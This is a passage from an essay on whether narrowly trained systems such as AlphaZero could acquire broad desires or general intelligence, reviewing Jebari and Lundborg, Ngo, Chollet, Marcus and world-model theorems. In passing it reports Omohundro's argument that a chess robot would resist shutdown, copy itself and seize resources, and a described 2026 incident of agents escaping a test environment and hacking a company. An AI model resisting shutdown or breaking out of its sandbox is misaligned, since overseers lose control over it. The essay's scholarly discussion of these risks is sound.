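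Jebari and Lundborg may well be right about a program that has practised in one fixed maze. But a program that practises in thousands of mazes with different predators can't rely on a memorised sequence of moves, and it might learn to avoid predators in general. Experiments would be needed to show which of these it learns, and they report none. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar hypothetical case. An agent learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and some other red objects, it might go to the door or to the nearest red thing. Its perfect training record is consistent with either aim, so we can't tell from it which one the agent has. Jebari and Lundborg assume the narrowest aim that fits the training.

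The AI safety researcher Linda Linsefors suggested to Jebari and Lundborg that a robot in the real world might be different from a program on a digital board. For example, a robotic lawnmower that finds that sticks jam its blades could come to want to get rid of the tree that drops them. Jebari and Lundborg answer that people read broad aims into machines that don't have them. A Roomba seems to want a clean floor, but its actual instructions are closer to "wander about at random, and change direction when you hit something". This is a good answer for Roombas, but they also say that desires about a model and desires about the real world play fundamentally the same role in action. If so, AlphaZero's digital board can't by itself explain why its desire is unproductive.

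### Ngo's reply

The AI researcher Richard Ngo published a reply soon after the article appeared. He first objects to its use of the word "intelligence". Legg and Hutter's definition has the phrase "achieve goals", but the published article, as Ngo quotes it, has "achieve its goals". The extra word changes the meaning considerably, because Legg and Hutter's measure requires success at many goals that the agent didn't choose. If only the agent's own goals count, an agent with an easy goal can score perfectly.

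Ngo's example is an agent whose only goal is to do nothing. It succeeds nearly everywhere without memory or planning. Jebari and Lundborg also require a superintelligent machine to outperform humans, but that doesn't exclude this agent, because people get hungry or bored and so are bad at doing nothing. Ngo says that by this standard, a rock could be superintelligent if it had the goal of behaving like a rock.

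In the preprint, Jebari and Lundborg instead define intelligence as "the ability to change the world in order to attain one's goals", and they don't cite Legg and Hutter. This definition excludes the idle agent, which changes nothing, but not an agent whose goal is some trivially easy change. The preprint already describes AlphaZero as superintelligent at chess without being general, so that claim can't have come from the misquotation. Ngo is right about the definition, but his correction does little to weaken the main argument, because none of the five premises depends on what "intelligence" means.

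Ngo would also prefer not to say that thermostats and vacuum cleaners have desires, and thinks it is enough to say that people designed them to do certain things. A reader's comment on his reply illustrates the purpose of the word "productive" with two robots. The first has code that simply makes it twitch, while the second tries to twitch as many times as it can before someone destroys it. Only the second has a reason to protect itself. Ngo would say that the first has no goal, while Jebari and Lundborg would say that it has an unproductive one. Ngo regards this as mostly a dispute about words, and he seems to be right.

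Ngo's main objection is to the third premise. Jebari and Lundborg say at one point that desires "can only be reinforced from within", by other desires. Ngo asks how a system could then get its first desire. An untrained network moves at random and doesn't want anything, but after training it behaves as if it wants to win. He thinks Jebari and Lundborg have confused two ways in which desires arise. An agent can reason from a desire it already has, as when a chess player who wants to win comes to want to protect the king. A desire can also arise because something changes the agent itself. In Ngo's example, an AI that learns to play StarCraft starts with no desires and ends up wanting to win because training has altered its parameters.

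Jebari and Lundborg can explain where a system's first desire comes from. Their abstract says that desires can come from an external influence, such as a programmer or natural selection, and a training process could count as one too. But this creates a problem for their argument. If training can give a system its first desire, it might also give the system a broad one, and the argument does not rule this out.

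The Bostrom passage they quote in a note adds to this difficulty. It concerns "agent-like purposive behavior" that emerges from "powerful search processes". Ngo points out that Bostrom's example is an evolutionary search, a process that tries out many candidates and keeps the better ones. In this example, the search finds something that has broad desires without acquiring them itself.

### Desires learned from human text

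In another comment on Ngo's reply, a reader objects that the article does not address systems like GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 learned by *next-token prediction*, which means repeatedly guessing the next piece of a text, across an enormous amount of human writing. Because the people who wrote those texts had aims, a model might predict the texts better if it learned how people pursue their aims. It might then be able to behave like an agent itself, even though nobody had deliberately given it a broad desire.

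The commenter expects Jebari and Lundborg to classify any such system as another Iron Ore AI, general from the start. That would make the argument circular, because the only way to tell whether a system belonged with AlphaZero or with Iron Ore AI would be to run it and see what happened.

The comment is a conjecture about what a text predictor might learn, and it offers no evidence that GPT-3 had learned this. It is also consistent with the third premise, since human writing is an outside influence. But it casts doubt on the reassurance that Jebari and Lundborg draw from their argument. They say that only someone who wanted a general agent would be likely to build Iron Ore AI, but a company that wanted good predictions of text might build something similar unintentionally.

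### Can a narrow desire produce a broad one?

Ngo's objections don't address the fourth premise, but it also has problems. Suppose that a collector wants one particular painting but can't afford it. She therefore comes to want money, and this desire leads her to change jobs, move to another city and learn to negotiate. A very specific desire seems to have produced one that directs behaviour in many more situations.

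Jebari and Lundborg could reply that the desire for the painting must have been productive all along, because it could produce the desire for money. This saves the premise by making it true by definition, since a desire then counts as at least as productive as anything it can lead to. But then nobody can tell how productive a desire is from its wording, because they would need to know what the agent could come to believe and do.

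This matters for the fifth premise, that AlphaZero's desire is unproductive. Jebari and Lundborg define a desire as a disposition to take *whatever* actions the agent believes are likely to bring something about. Suppose a machine wanted only a winning position on a digital board, but also understood computers and people. By their definition, that desire would direct the machine's behaviour far beyond the board, disposing it to bribe its opponent to blunder, or to tamper with the opposing program, if it thought either would work.

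Other writers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same example. Omohundro (2008) opens with a chess-playing robot and argues that, without special precautions, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reasons that a robot that has been turned off plays no chess, so a robot that wants to play good chess should try to stay on. *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, replies that this makes no sense because a chess program's goals have meaning only within the space of moves it searches.

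The Utrecht reply is right about AlphaZero, which takes a board position as input and outputs a move. It can't represent a power switch, so it can't guard one. Omohundro's robot needs to know much more than that. Whether a machine tries to win only by making moves on the board depends on what else it can know and do, and the two sides assume very different machines.

In Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, decision theory is used to test the wider claim that many different ends call for the same means.

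Gallow finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would, if rational, lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its desires. So agents with very different desires would tend to favour some of the same means, at least if they understand their choices, but AlphaZero never faces a choice about whether to keep its desires.

The fifth premise is therefore true of AlphaZero, but mainly because of what its makers let it perceive, represent and do. Jebari and Lundborg attribute AlphaZero's limits to its desires. If they come from its beliefs and available actions instead, a system with equally narrow aims that could keep learning about the world might not stay specialised.

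### If training is part of the agent

Ngo notes that researchers define "agent" differently. Some use the word for the policy alone and treat training as a separate process that changes it, while others include the training process in the agent. He thinks the difference between generality that emerges spontaneously and generality that people create by accident depends largely on this arbitrary choice.

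In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that whether something is an agent always depends on prior choices, including where to draw its boundary and what to count as a real goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that goal, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, so some further principle has to rule such goals out. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a matter of the observer's perspective and not an objective feature of the system.

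It is possible to accept that objection and still find that the boundary matters. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a test: an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose that someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat carries on as before, so it fails the test. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning. The training process counts as part of an agent, but the finished policy generally doesn't count as one, because its parameters no longer change. (They note that Ngo has a much stronger notion of agency in mind, which includes self-awareness.)

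AlphaZero is a less clear case because it uses search. If someone changed the rules in its simulator, the search could choose different moves without retraining, although the network's estimates would be poor. But the search would still be selecting moves to win a board game.

If "agent" means the trained player, Jebari and Lundborg's conclusion is correct. A finished chess network won't develop broad desires on its own. Few people thought it would, and the hypothesis that reward is enough doesn't require it to.

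If "agent" includes the training process, the argument no longer works, because changes to the parameters happen inside the agent and can create desires that didn't come from earlier ones. Jebari and Lundborg might say that the combined system had one desire from the start, to increase its reward. But how productive that desire is would depend on what earns the reward and on the world the system learns in. For AlphaZero, both are confined to a board game, so the combined system stays narrow, though it might not in a richer world. Ngo says that general agency might develop during training if the environment is complex enough, which is close to what Silver and colleagues conjecture.

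### Evolution as precedent and objection

Evolution is the only known process that has produced general agents. To a first approximation, it selects only for how well organisms pass on their genes, including through relatives, yet it produced animals that want food, company, safety and many other things. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to distinguish what a system is optimised for from what it tries to achieve. Evolution optimised humans for passing on their genes, but people pursue their own aims, and some decide not to have children.

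Jebari and Lundborg accept that this could look like a counterexample. They reply that selection acts on organisms from outside, like a programmer, and that no specialised animal reasoned its way to broader desires. Selection also needed billions of years of random variation and a changing environment. They grant that an AI could become general through selection without human involvement, but consider this unlikely because evolutionary methods in computing are slow and inefficient unless researchers guide them.

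Anyone who gives this reply can keep the argument's conclusion, but must concede most of what supporters of the reward hypothesis want. AlphaZero's training process also acts on the player from outside. If an outside process with one criterion can produce general agents, then a narrow criterion does not prove that training will fail to do so.

Jebari and Lundborg contrast AlphaZero's training penalty with pain to show how far AlphaZero is from an animal. Training penalises AlphaZero only for losing at chess, and its makers would have to supply a new penalty before it could learn Tetris. Pain covers a huge range of dangers, and a person who has been hurt by one thing learns to avoid many things like it. But evolution produced pain while selecting only for reproduction, so a process that does not select for generality can still produce a general signal of this kind.

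This precedent shows that selecting for one criterion can lead to general minds, not that it usually does. Animals evolved in a varied world full of rivals, predators and changing weather, whereas nothing would push a process that selected only for winning at chess to produce anything but chess players. Even in that varied world, most lineages never became general. Plants, for example, pass on their genes very successfully with what Hubinger and colleagues describe as heuristics that evolution selected in advance. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that their analogy would not survive intense scrutiny.

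The billions of years that evolution took are harder to interpret. Mutations are random, while AlphaZero's training calculates which way to adjust each parameter to reduce its errors. That could make training far faster than evolution, but we still don't know how long training would need to produce a general agent, or whether it ever would.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which hold across contexts and come with a drive for self-preservation, from the narrow, context-bound goals that people program into machines. He thinks millions of rounds of selection in the wild could give machines drives like those of evolved creatures, but intelligence alone would not. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls selection a proven source of selfish and aggressive creatures, and says the argument from shared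 means rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

Readers of Boudry's essay objected that recent AI agents already pursue goals in ways their developers didn't intend. They cited an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is good evidence that a system with a limited assignment can act well outside it when it knows enough about computers, but much weaker evidence that a specialised agent can become general, because OpenAI's agents ran on language models that already had broad abilities.

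Boudry also compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals. In *The Selfish Machine?*, he and Friederich answer a claim by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that natural selection will give AI systems instincts for self-preservation, dominance and gathering resources. They argue that developers select for traits they want, such as docility, so the results need not resemble those of selection in the wild. That may be a reason to expect less aggressive machines, but not specialised ones. Domestication produced dogs, which are Jebari and Lundborg's own example of a general agent.

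## The case that skill at a task is not intelligence

Jebari and Lundborg's doubts about AlphaZero concern its desires. Other sceptics question what its victories show about its intelligence. They think engineers can bring a machine to almost any level of skill at a fixed task through built-in knowledge and practice, so a machine that plays superb chess may have very little intelligence.

### What a chess champion was supposed to reveal

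In 1973 Allen Newell, a psychologist and pioneer of computer science, listed what chess involves for a human player: search, complex perception and memory, planning, evaluation, and several kinds of learning, including study from books. If a machine needed all of this to win, building a champion would reveal a great deal about human thought. Chollet (2019) writes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that this hope ended after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, when researchers realised that they had learned how to build a chess program but very little about the mind.

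François Chollet, then at Google, thinks the mistake was reasoning about machines as if they were people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn, which they can also use for other tasks. A machine can reach the same level by shortcuts that no person could take. General abilities make it possible to master chess, but Chollet sees "no clear path from the specific to the general".

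Chollet argues that skill at a task is a product of intelligence, not intelligence itself. The intelligence behind Deep Blue belonged to the engineers who worked out how a machine could play chess, and the program only recorded their answer, as paper records a proof. He therefore rejects the complaint, common among people who build AI systems, that critics refuse to call anything intelligent once a machine can do it. His argument is less convincing for AlphaZero, which learned most of its chess without being taught by engineers.

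The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term *first-step fallacy*, which he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, for the habit of counting every success at a narrow task as progress towards general intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell (2021) revived the charge in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, giving Deep Blue, IBM's Watson system and GPT-3 as examples of supposed first steps. Dreyfus thought that common sense was the obstacle people kept failing to foresee, and Mitchell agrees.

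The monkey comparison works because we already know that trees don't reach the moon. Nobody knows whether AI methods have a similar limit. The fallacy is to assume that an early success shows how far an approach will go, and some approaches may still go a long way. Of Mitchell's own examples, Deep Blue led to nothing broader, but language models of GPT-3's kind went on to handle a far wider range of tasks than any game-playing program.

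Mitchell also blames the vocabulary of the field. She quotes Silver as saying that AlphaGo, late in one match, "thought it would win". Such phrases are convenient, but they encourage people to assume that the machine has a human player's other capacities too. We expect a person who has *learned* something to be able to use it in other contexts, and Mitchell points out that getting machines to do this is still an open research problem.

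### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet asks us to imagine a program that stores situations from a video game, each with a good response. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and uses that response. With enough examples, this program could play any video game well. More examples would keep raising its skill but would never make it better at handling something truly unfamiliar.

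His real example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, a system's score on one task is

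score = value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is the average score over some chosen range of tasks. The value is how much we care about the task, and the skill is the level that the system has to reach. A learner that reaches this level only some of the time earns proportionately less. The other quantities depend on the shortest program that performs the task well enough, which I'll call the solution. Chollet measures programs by the same notion of shortest length that Legg and Hutter use for K.

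- *Priors* are the share of the solution that the system already contains before training.
- *Experience* is the share that each new piece of training data could supply and the system doesn't yet have, added up over all the steps of training. If a slow learner fails to take something in, the same information counts again the next time, so the total can exceed 1.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share that would still be missing if we had both the untrained system and the simplest program that does perfectly in training.

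Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true above zero", but it fails the test, where the point −0.1 is true. A more complicated program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have passed. If the simplest training rule also passes the test, the difficulty is zero and so is the score, because the task did not require the system to handle anything new.

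Suppose three systems reach the same skill on the same task, with value and skill both equal to 1. The other numbers are invented.

| System | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly pre-programmed | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.50 |

A test of skill alone would rank the three equally. The slow learner counts as less intelligent both because it needed more experience and because its long practice covered so many situations that the test contained little it hadn't met.

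### AlphaZero and a human master

Chollet would score AlphaZero's training process for intelligence, but not the finished chess network, however well it plays. He calls such a network a "skill program".

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) estimates that Lee Sedol, the Go champion whom AlphaGo beat 4–1, had played about 50,000 games in his life. AlphaZero played 21 million in training, but comparing these totals would be unfair to it because it finished far above Lee's level. Chollet insists on comparing learners at a level of skill that both can reach. Silver and colleagues report that after 165,000 of its 700,000 training steps, AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. If it generated games at a steady rate, it had played about 5 million by then, a hundred times as many as Lee.

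The gap in chess looks larger. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that AlphaZero needed about 20 million games to reach superhuman chess. Someone who spent 20,000 hours playing hour-long games would play 20,000, a thousandth as many. Even then they might not become a master, since *Answering research questions without calculating the mean* mentions players who never did despite putting in more than 20,000 hours.

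These ratios are rough. Lee also had teachers and books, which passed on what other people had learned from millions of games, and he came to Go with everything a child learns before starting to play. AlphaZero had none of this, but it started with the rules and a search procedure. Chollet advises against comparing systems that begin with such different knowledge. Still, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* points out that after a few games a person can beat someone who has only just learned the rules, and AlphaZero learned far more slowly than that.

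Taken literally, Chollet's formula gives AlphaZero a low score for a different reason. The rules of chess determine the result of perfect play from every position, so a short program that contained the rules and searched every line to the end would play perfectly, given enough time. Chollet measures complexity by a program's length, not its running time. By that standard, AlphaZero has almost the whole solution before its first game because it starts with the rules. Its priors are therefore close to 1, its 44 million games count as almost no experience, and the generalisation difficulty is close to zero.

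Chollet treats computational efficiency as separate from his formula, though others could add it. For chess, this leaves out most of what is interesting, because AlphaZero's training turns rules it already has into good judgement with an amount of computation that is feasible on real computers. The informal complaint that AlphaZero needed too much practice is easier to apply than the mathematics.

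*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that such learning is one sign of it. A machine that needed an enormous amount of practice to learn, but could then achieve almost any goal in almost any environment, would be general in the ordinary sense but do badly on Chollet's measure. Chollet's best reply is that nobody can practise for an unforeseen situation, so a learner that needs so much practice will eventually meet something it can't handle.

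### What DeepMind built in

Skill can also come from built-in knowledge. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus examined how much of it AlphaZero and its predecessors had. DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero as starting from a blank slate and mastering Go "without human knowledge". Marcus divides what a mind depends on into innate algorithms, innate ways of representing things, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience.

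AlphaZero's programmers built in tree search, the rules, the layout of the board and convolutional layers, which allow its network to recognise a pattern wherever it occurs on the board. Roitblat later made a similar complaint, but Marcus adds a useful comparison with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games. That system had no built-in rules or search and received only the pixels on the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves. Marcus suspects, without evidence, that DeepMind tried it on Go, failed and kept quiet. But it plausibly couldn't have learned to play Go at the highest level, and if so, some of AlphaZero's strength must come from machinery that the Atari system lacked.

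Marcus also lists things that a human Go player can do and AlphaZero can't, including saying whether the position is symmetrical, playing on a board of another size, and learning the rules of a new game. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) adds that people can learn to search through moves and countermoves. Marcus concludes that AlphaZero's success shows only that its machinery is enough for games like chess and Go. He expects a game like Diplomacy, in which players form coalitions, to require different machinery.

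The 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues contains most of a reply. They changed only one setting between games, the random noise that makes the program explore unusual moves, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves. AlphaGo Zero had used the symmetry of the Go board by rotating and reflecting positions, but AlphaZero did not, even in Go. The network also learned chess, although convolutional layers suit chess less well than Go. A pattern of stones means much the same in most parts of a Go board, while a pawn's moves depend on its rank and a queen can cross the whole chessboard in one move.

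So DeepMind didn't have to tailor the machinery closely to each game. MuZero learns a substitute for the rules, which removes another part of Marcus's complaint, but not the part about tree search.

Marcus thinks that AI researchers should build more knowledge into their systems, starting with notions such as objects, places and causes, which infants seem to have very early. He admits that this proposal is weaker than his criticism, because nobody had systematically tested which built-in knowledge helps across many kinds of problem. He also rejects the reply that evolution is just learning on a longer timescale, because a definition that loose would make even rock formations products of learning.

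He may well be right about what "intelligence" means. But the wider question is whether optimisation can produce general intelligence, and natural selection, a form of optimisation, gave people their innate machinery. An outside process might also give a machine useful built-in knowledge without an engineer having to write it.

### Are people general?

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field should stop aiming at generality, because humans don't have it either. One co-author is the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who told Marcus in a 2017 debate that machines needed none of the ten innate components on Marcus's list. The paper argues that evolution made people good at what survival required and poor at most other things. In its view, we call Magnus Carlsen good at chess only because other people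 are so bad at it, and a programmer can now write a much stronger player without great difficulty.

Their proposed replacement is *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. A system has this kind of intelligence if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

They support specialisation with the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that all learning methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. A method can therefore do better on some problems only by being suited to them and doing worse on others. Because computing power is limited, they also expect a machine that folds both proteins and laundry to fold proteins less well than a specialist, unless it has specialised parts and sends each task to the right one. A general system could have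 this structure, so the argument is more about how to organise such a system than about whether one is possible.

Chollet had already described humans as highly specialised. For example, people can quickly find a nearly optimal short route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. Chollet also agrees with Goldfeder and colleagues that what matters is learning rather than finished performance. But he keeps the word "general" in a limited sense, which they call a contradiction, and he thinks human abilities are the only practical benchmark, which they call too narrow.

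Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that people who deny that humans have general intelligence are confusing it with universal intelligence. They say the brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

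This is true but proves less than it seems to. Almost all possible problems have no pattern, and nobody will ever want them solved. Chollet notes that the theorem weights all problems equally, while our universe, with its particular laws, presents only some of them. A system that could learn everything people find worth doing would be general enough for the dispute about AlphaZero.

The Carlsen example also fits badly with the paper's own measure, speed of learning, because it compares finished skill. Whether AlphaZero learns faster than a person depends on whether speed is measured by time or by number of games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, much faster than any person could learn to play at that level, but it learned far more slowly per game than a human master. Goldfeder and colleagues don't settle which measure should count, while Chollet at least tries to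 by dividing by experience.

### Poor evidence, or a dead end?

Chollet argues that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task itself consists of learning many new tasks. If he is right, AlphaZero's record at chess is no evidence of general intelligence. But this wouldn't show that narrow training can't produce general intelligence, since a system could be generally intelligent even if its skill at chess isn't evidence of it.

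Chollet supports the stronger conclusion by arguing that once someone has set an objective, the search for a solution tends to take every shortcut the objective allows. This is a good argument about chess, which a program can win without common sense or language, but supporters of *Reward is enough* already accept that conclusion about chess.

The real disagreement is about richer tasks. Chollet's lookup program can master any task for which engineers can generate unlimited examples, but they can't do this for tasks in the physical world. He cites a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough for a network to learn to drive a car by imitating correct answers. In situations it hasn't memorised, a learner can do better only by generalising better. Chollet's reasoning therefore partly supports the idea that one reward could favour general abilities in a rich enough world. It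 doesn't show that a learner would acquire them, because the learner might keep driving badly.

Chollet suggests treating the creation of an intelligent system as an optimisation problem, with a computable approximation of his own measure as the objective, so he does not object to maximising a single number. He also allowed in 2019 that methods based on deep learning might turn out to generalise more strongly than they had so far. He said researchers would have to show this by measuring how well such systems handle unfamiliar tasks, such as the ARC puzzles he published with the paper, rather than by beating people at another video game.

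## When success at tasks requires a model of the world

Silver and colleagues argue that a rich environment demands many abilities, but they mostly assume that an agent couldn't succeed without them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) have proved this for one ability, predicting what an action will lead to. In *General agents contain world models*, they show that any agent that does well enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment.

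In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses. The "good regulator" theorem, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, seemed to point the other way. It holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues think it shows only that an agent that keeps its environment as orderly as possible must act deterministically. They note that an agent that does the same thing in every situation also meets that condition, so by that standard a heater that never switches off could count as a model of the room.

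The term "world model" is also loose. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use it for programs that predict the next state of a system, video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as containing a model implicitly. Richens and colleagues define the term strictly. Their world model closely estimates the true probability that an action will lead from one state of the environment to another, for every action and every pair of states.

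### Goals, depth and failure rate

The environment in the proof has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the state in full, the transition probabilities don't change over time, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent receives a goal instead of a reward, and it chooses each action using a policy that depends on the goal and everything that has happened so far.

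A simple goal requires the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals combine simple ones in a fixed order. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger. A goal can also allow alternatives, such as cleaning the same two rooms in the opposite order. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*, n, which is 3 for the robot.

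In a world that involves chance, even a perfect agent sometimes fails, so the proof compares each agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent whose *failure rate*, d, is 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. The agent has to meet this standard for every goal of depth n or less.

Theorem 1 states that the policy of such an agent fixes an estimate of each P, with an error of at most

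√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

For an outcome as uncertain as a coin toss, with P equal to 0.5, the formula gives these limits:

| Depth of goals, n | Largest error, d = 0.1 | Largest error, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.24 |
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

At depth 2 the theorem puts no useful limit on the error, because no guess at a probability of 0.5 can be wrong by more than 0.5. At depth 101, with a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate must lie between about 0.43 and 0.57. More surprisingly, an agent with d = 0.9 (right-hand column) may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, yet it still needs an accurate model if it can sustain that rate for goals a thousand steps deep.

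The agent can remain ignorant of rare events. If an action has one chance in a hundred of some outcome, the limit on the error at depth 101 is about 0.015. This is larger than the probability, so the agent could treat the outcome as impossible. But when P is exactly 0 or 1, the formula gives an error of zero at any depth above 1.

### How an either-or goal gives away a probability

Suppose a robot stands near a machine with a lever, and each pull produces a token with probability 0.3. We don't know this number and want to find out whether the robot does. We give it a goal it can meet in two ways. It can raise its left arm and then get *at most* k tokens in ten pulls, or raise its right arm and then get *more than* k. Once it has raised an arm, it can only keep returning to the lever and pulling, so its choice of arm is in effect a bet on whether it will get more than k tokens.

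| k | Chance of at most k tokens | Chance of more than k | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

We ask about k = 0, then 1, then 2, and watch for the change of arm. The best possible agent changes at 3, and 3 tokens in 10 pulls gives an estimate of 0.3. (Each pull adds two sub-goals, pulling the lever and getting the required outcome, so with the raised arm this goal has a depth of 21.)

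An imperfect robot gives a less exact answer. With a failure rate of 0.1, it may back the less likely alternative only if that alternative is at least nine-tenths as likely as the other, which doesn't happen anywhere in the table. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may back either alternative at k = 2 and k = 3, so the change may come at 2, 3 or 4 and the estimate may be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. More pulls would narrow the range.

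Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model. The procedure doesn't examine the agent's internals and is the same for every agent and environment, so the information it recovers about the environment must come from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues show that the policy contains this information, but they don't claim that the agent uses it to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense.

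### Why one step ahead is not enough

The theorem does not apply to agents that optimise only for the next step. Suppose the robot has two levers and its goal is to get a token on its next pull. It needs to know which lever is better, but not by how much. It should choose the first lever whether the levers' probabilities of giving a token are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.31 and 0.30.

Theorem 2 shows that even if an agent is optimal for every goal it must reach immediately after its first action, its policy gives no information about the value of any probability P. The proof considers environments in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices are compatible with any value of P. An agent needs a world model when it must choose between long courses of action, because the best choice then depends on how likely each step is.

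### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tried their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, and they trained ten agents for each amount of experience. They then estimated the probabilities from the agents' choices alone, using a simplified version of the procedure. The average errors include these:

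| Longest goals used | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

More experience helped throughout, but longer goals soon stopped helping, probably because the agents had learned only so much. The researchers also measured the depth, n, that goals could reach before an agent's average failure rate passed 4%. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, much as the theorem would suggest.

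At every depth, each of these agents failed completely at some goals, so no failure rate below 1 held for every goal, and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked, which suggests that good average performance may be enough. But the researchers had built each agent around an explicit model, which it used to choose its actions. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from an agent's behaviour when the agent has one. It doesn't test whether an agent would develop a model without being designed to have one.

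### Randomness, hidden states and uneven skill

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The original proof covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same circumstances. Cifuentes extends it to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because a robot that tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and we could learn nothing from its choices. The guarantee for random agents is weaker. For P = 0.5, d = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the largest possible error is about 0.12, compared with 0.07 in the original theorem.

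The other extension covers environments that the agent sees only in part. Oddly, even if every state looked the same to the agent, it would still need to know the true probabilities to do well. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals still refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the probabilities. The result also assumes that the agent has unlimited time, and it might not hold if slowness were penalised.

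In practice, an agent often has to learn from experience how its particular environment works. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies a version of this problem in which an agent must succeed across a family of environments that differ in some hidden factor. Nothing in the agent's input identifies the environment, so it has to store in memory whatever it learns about which one it is in.

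In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption that one failure rate covers every goal. They start from Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis and prove that, for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal agent with no memory will fail more often than that at some goal, perhaps a very deep one. They expect real agents to know their world in pieces. For example, an agent that shops online has to know exactly what happens when it logs in or submits an order, but it can be completely wrong about pages it never needs.

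Lu and colleagues therefore give a separate guarantee for each transition. If an agent handles goals that depend on one transition well, its policy must contain a good estimate of that transition's probability, even if it gets other things wrong. Their procedure for certifying a transition requires the true probability as an input, so it is mainly useful to someone who already knows the environment. The original proof by Richens and colleagues is also less vulnerable to Lu and colleagues' objection than it first appears, because recovering one probability at a given precision only requires the agent to be competent at a small family of goals, not all goals up to depth n.

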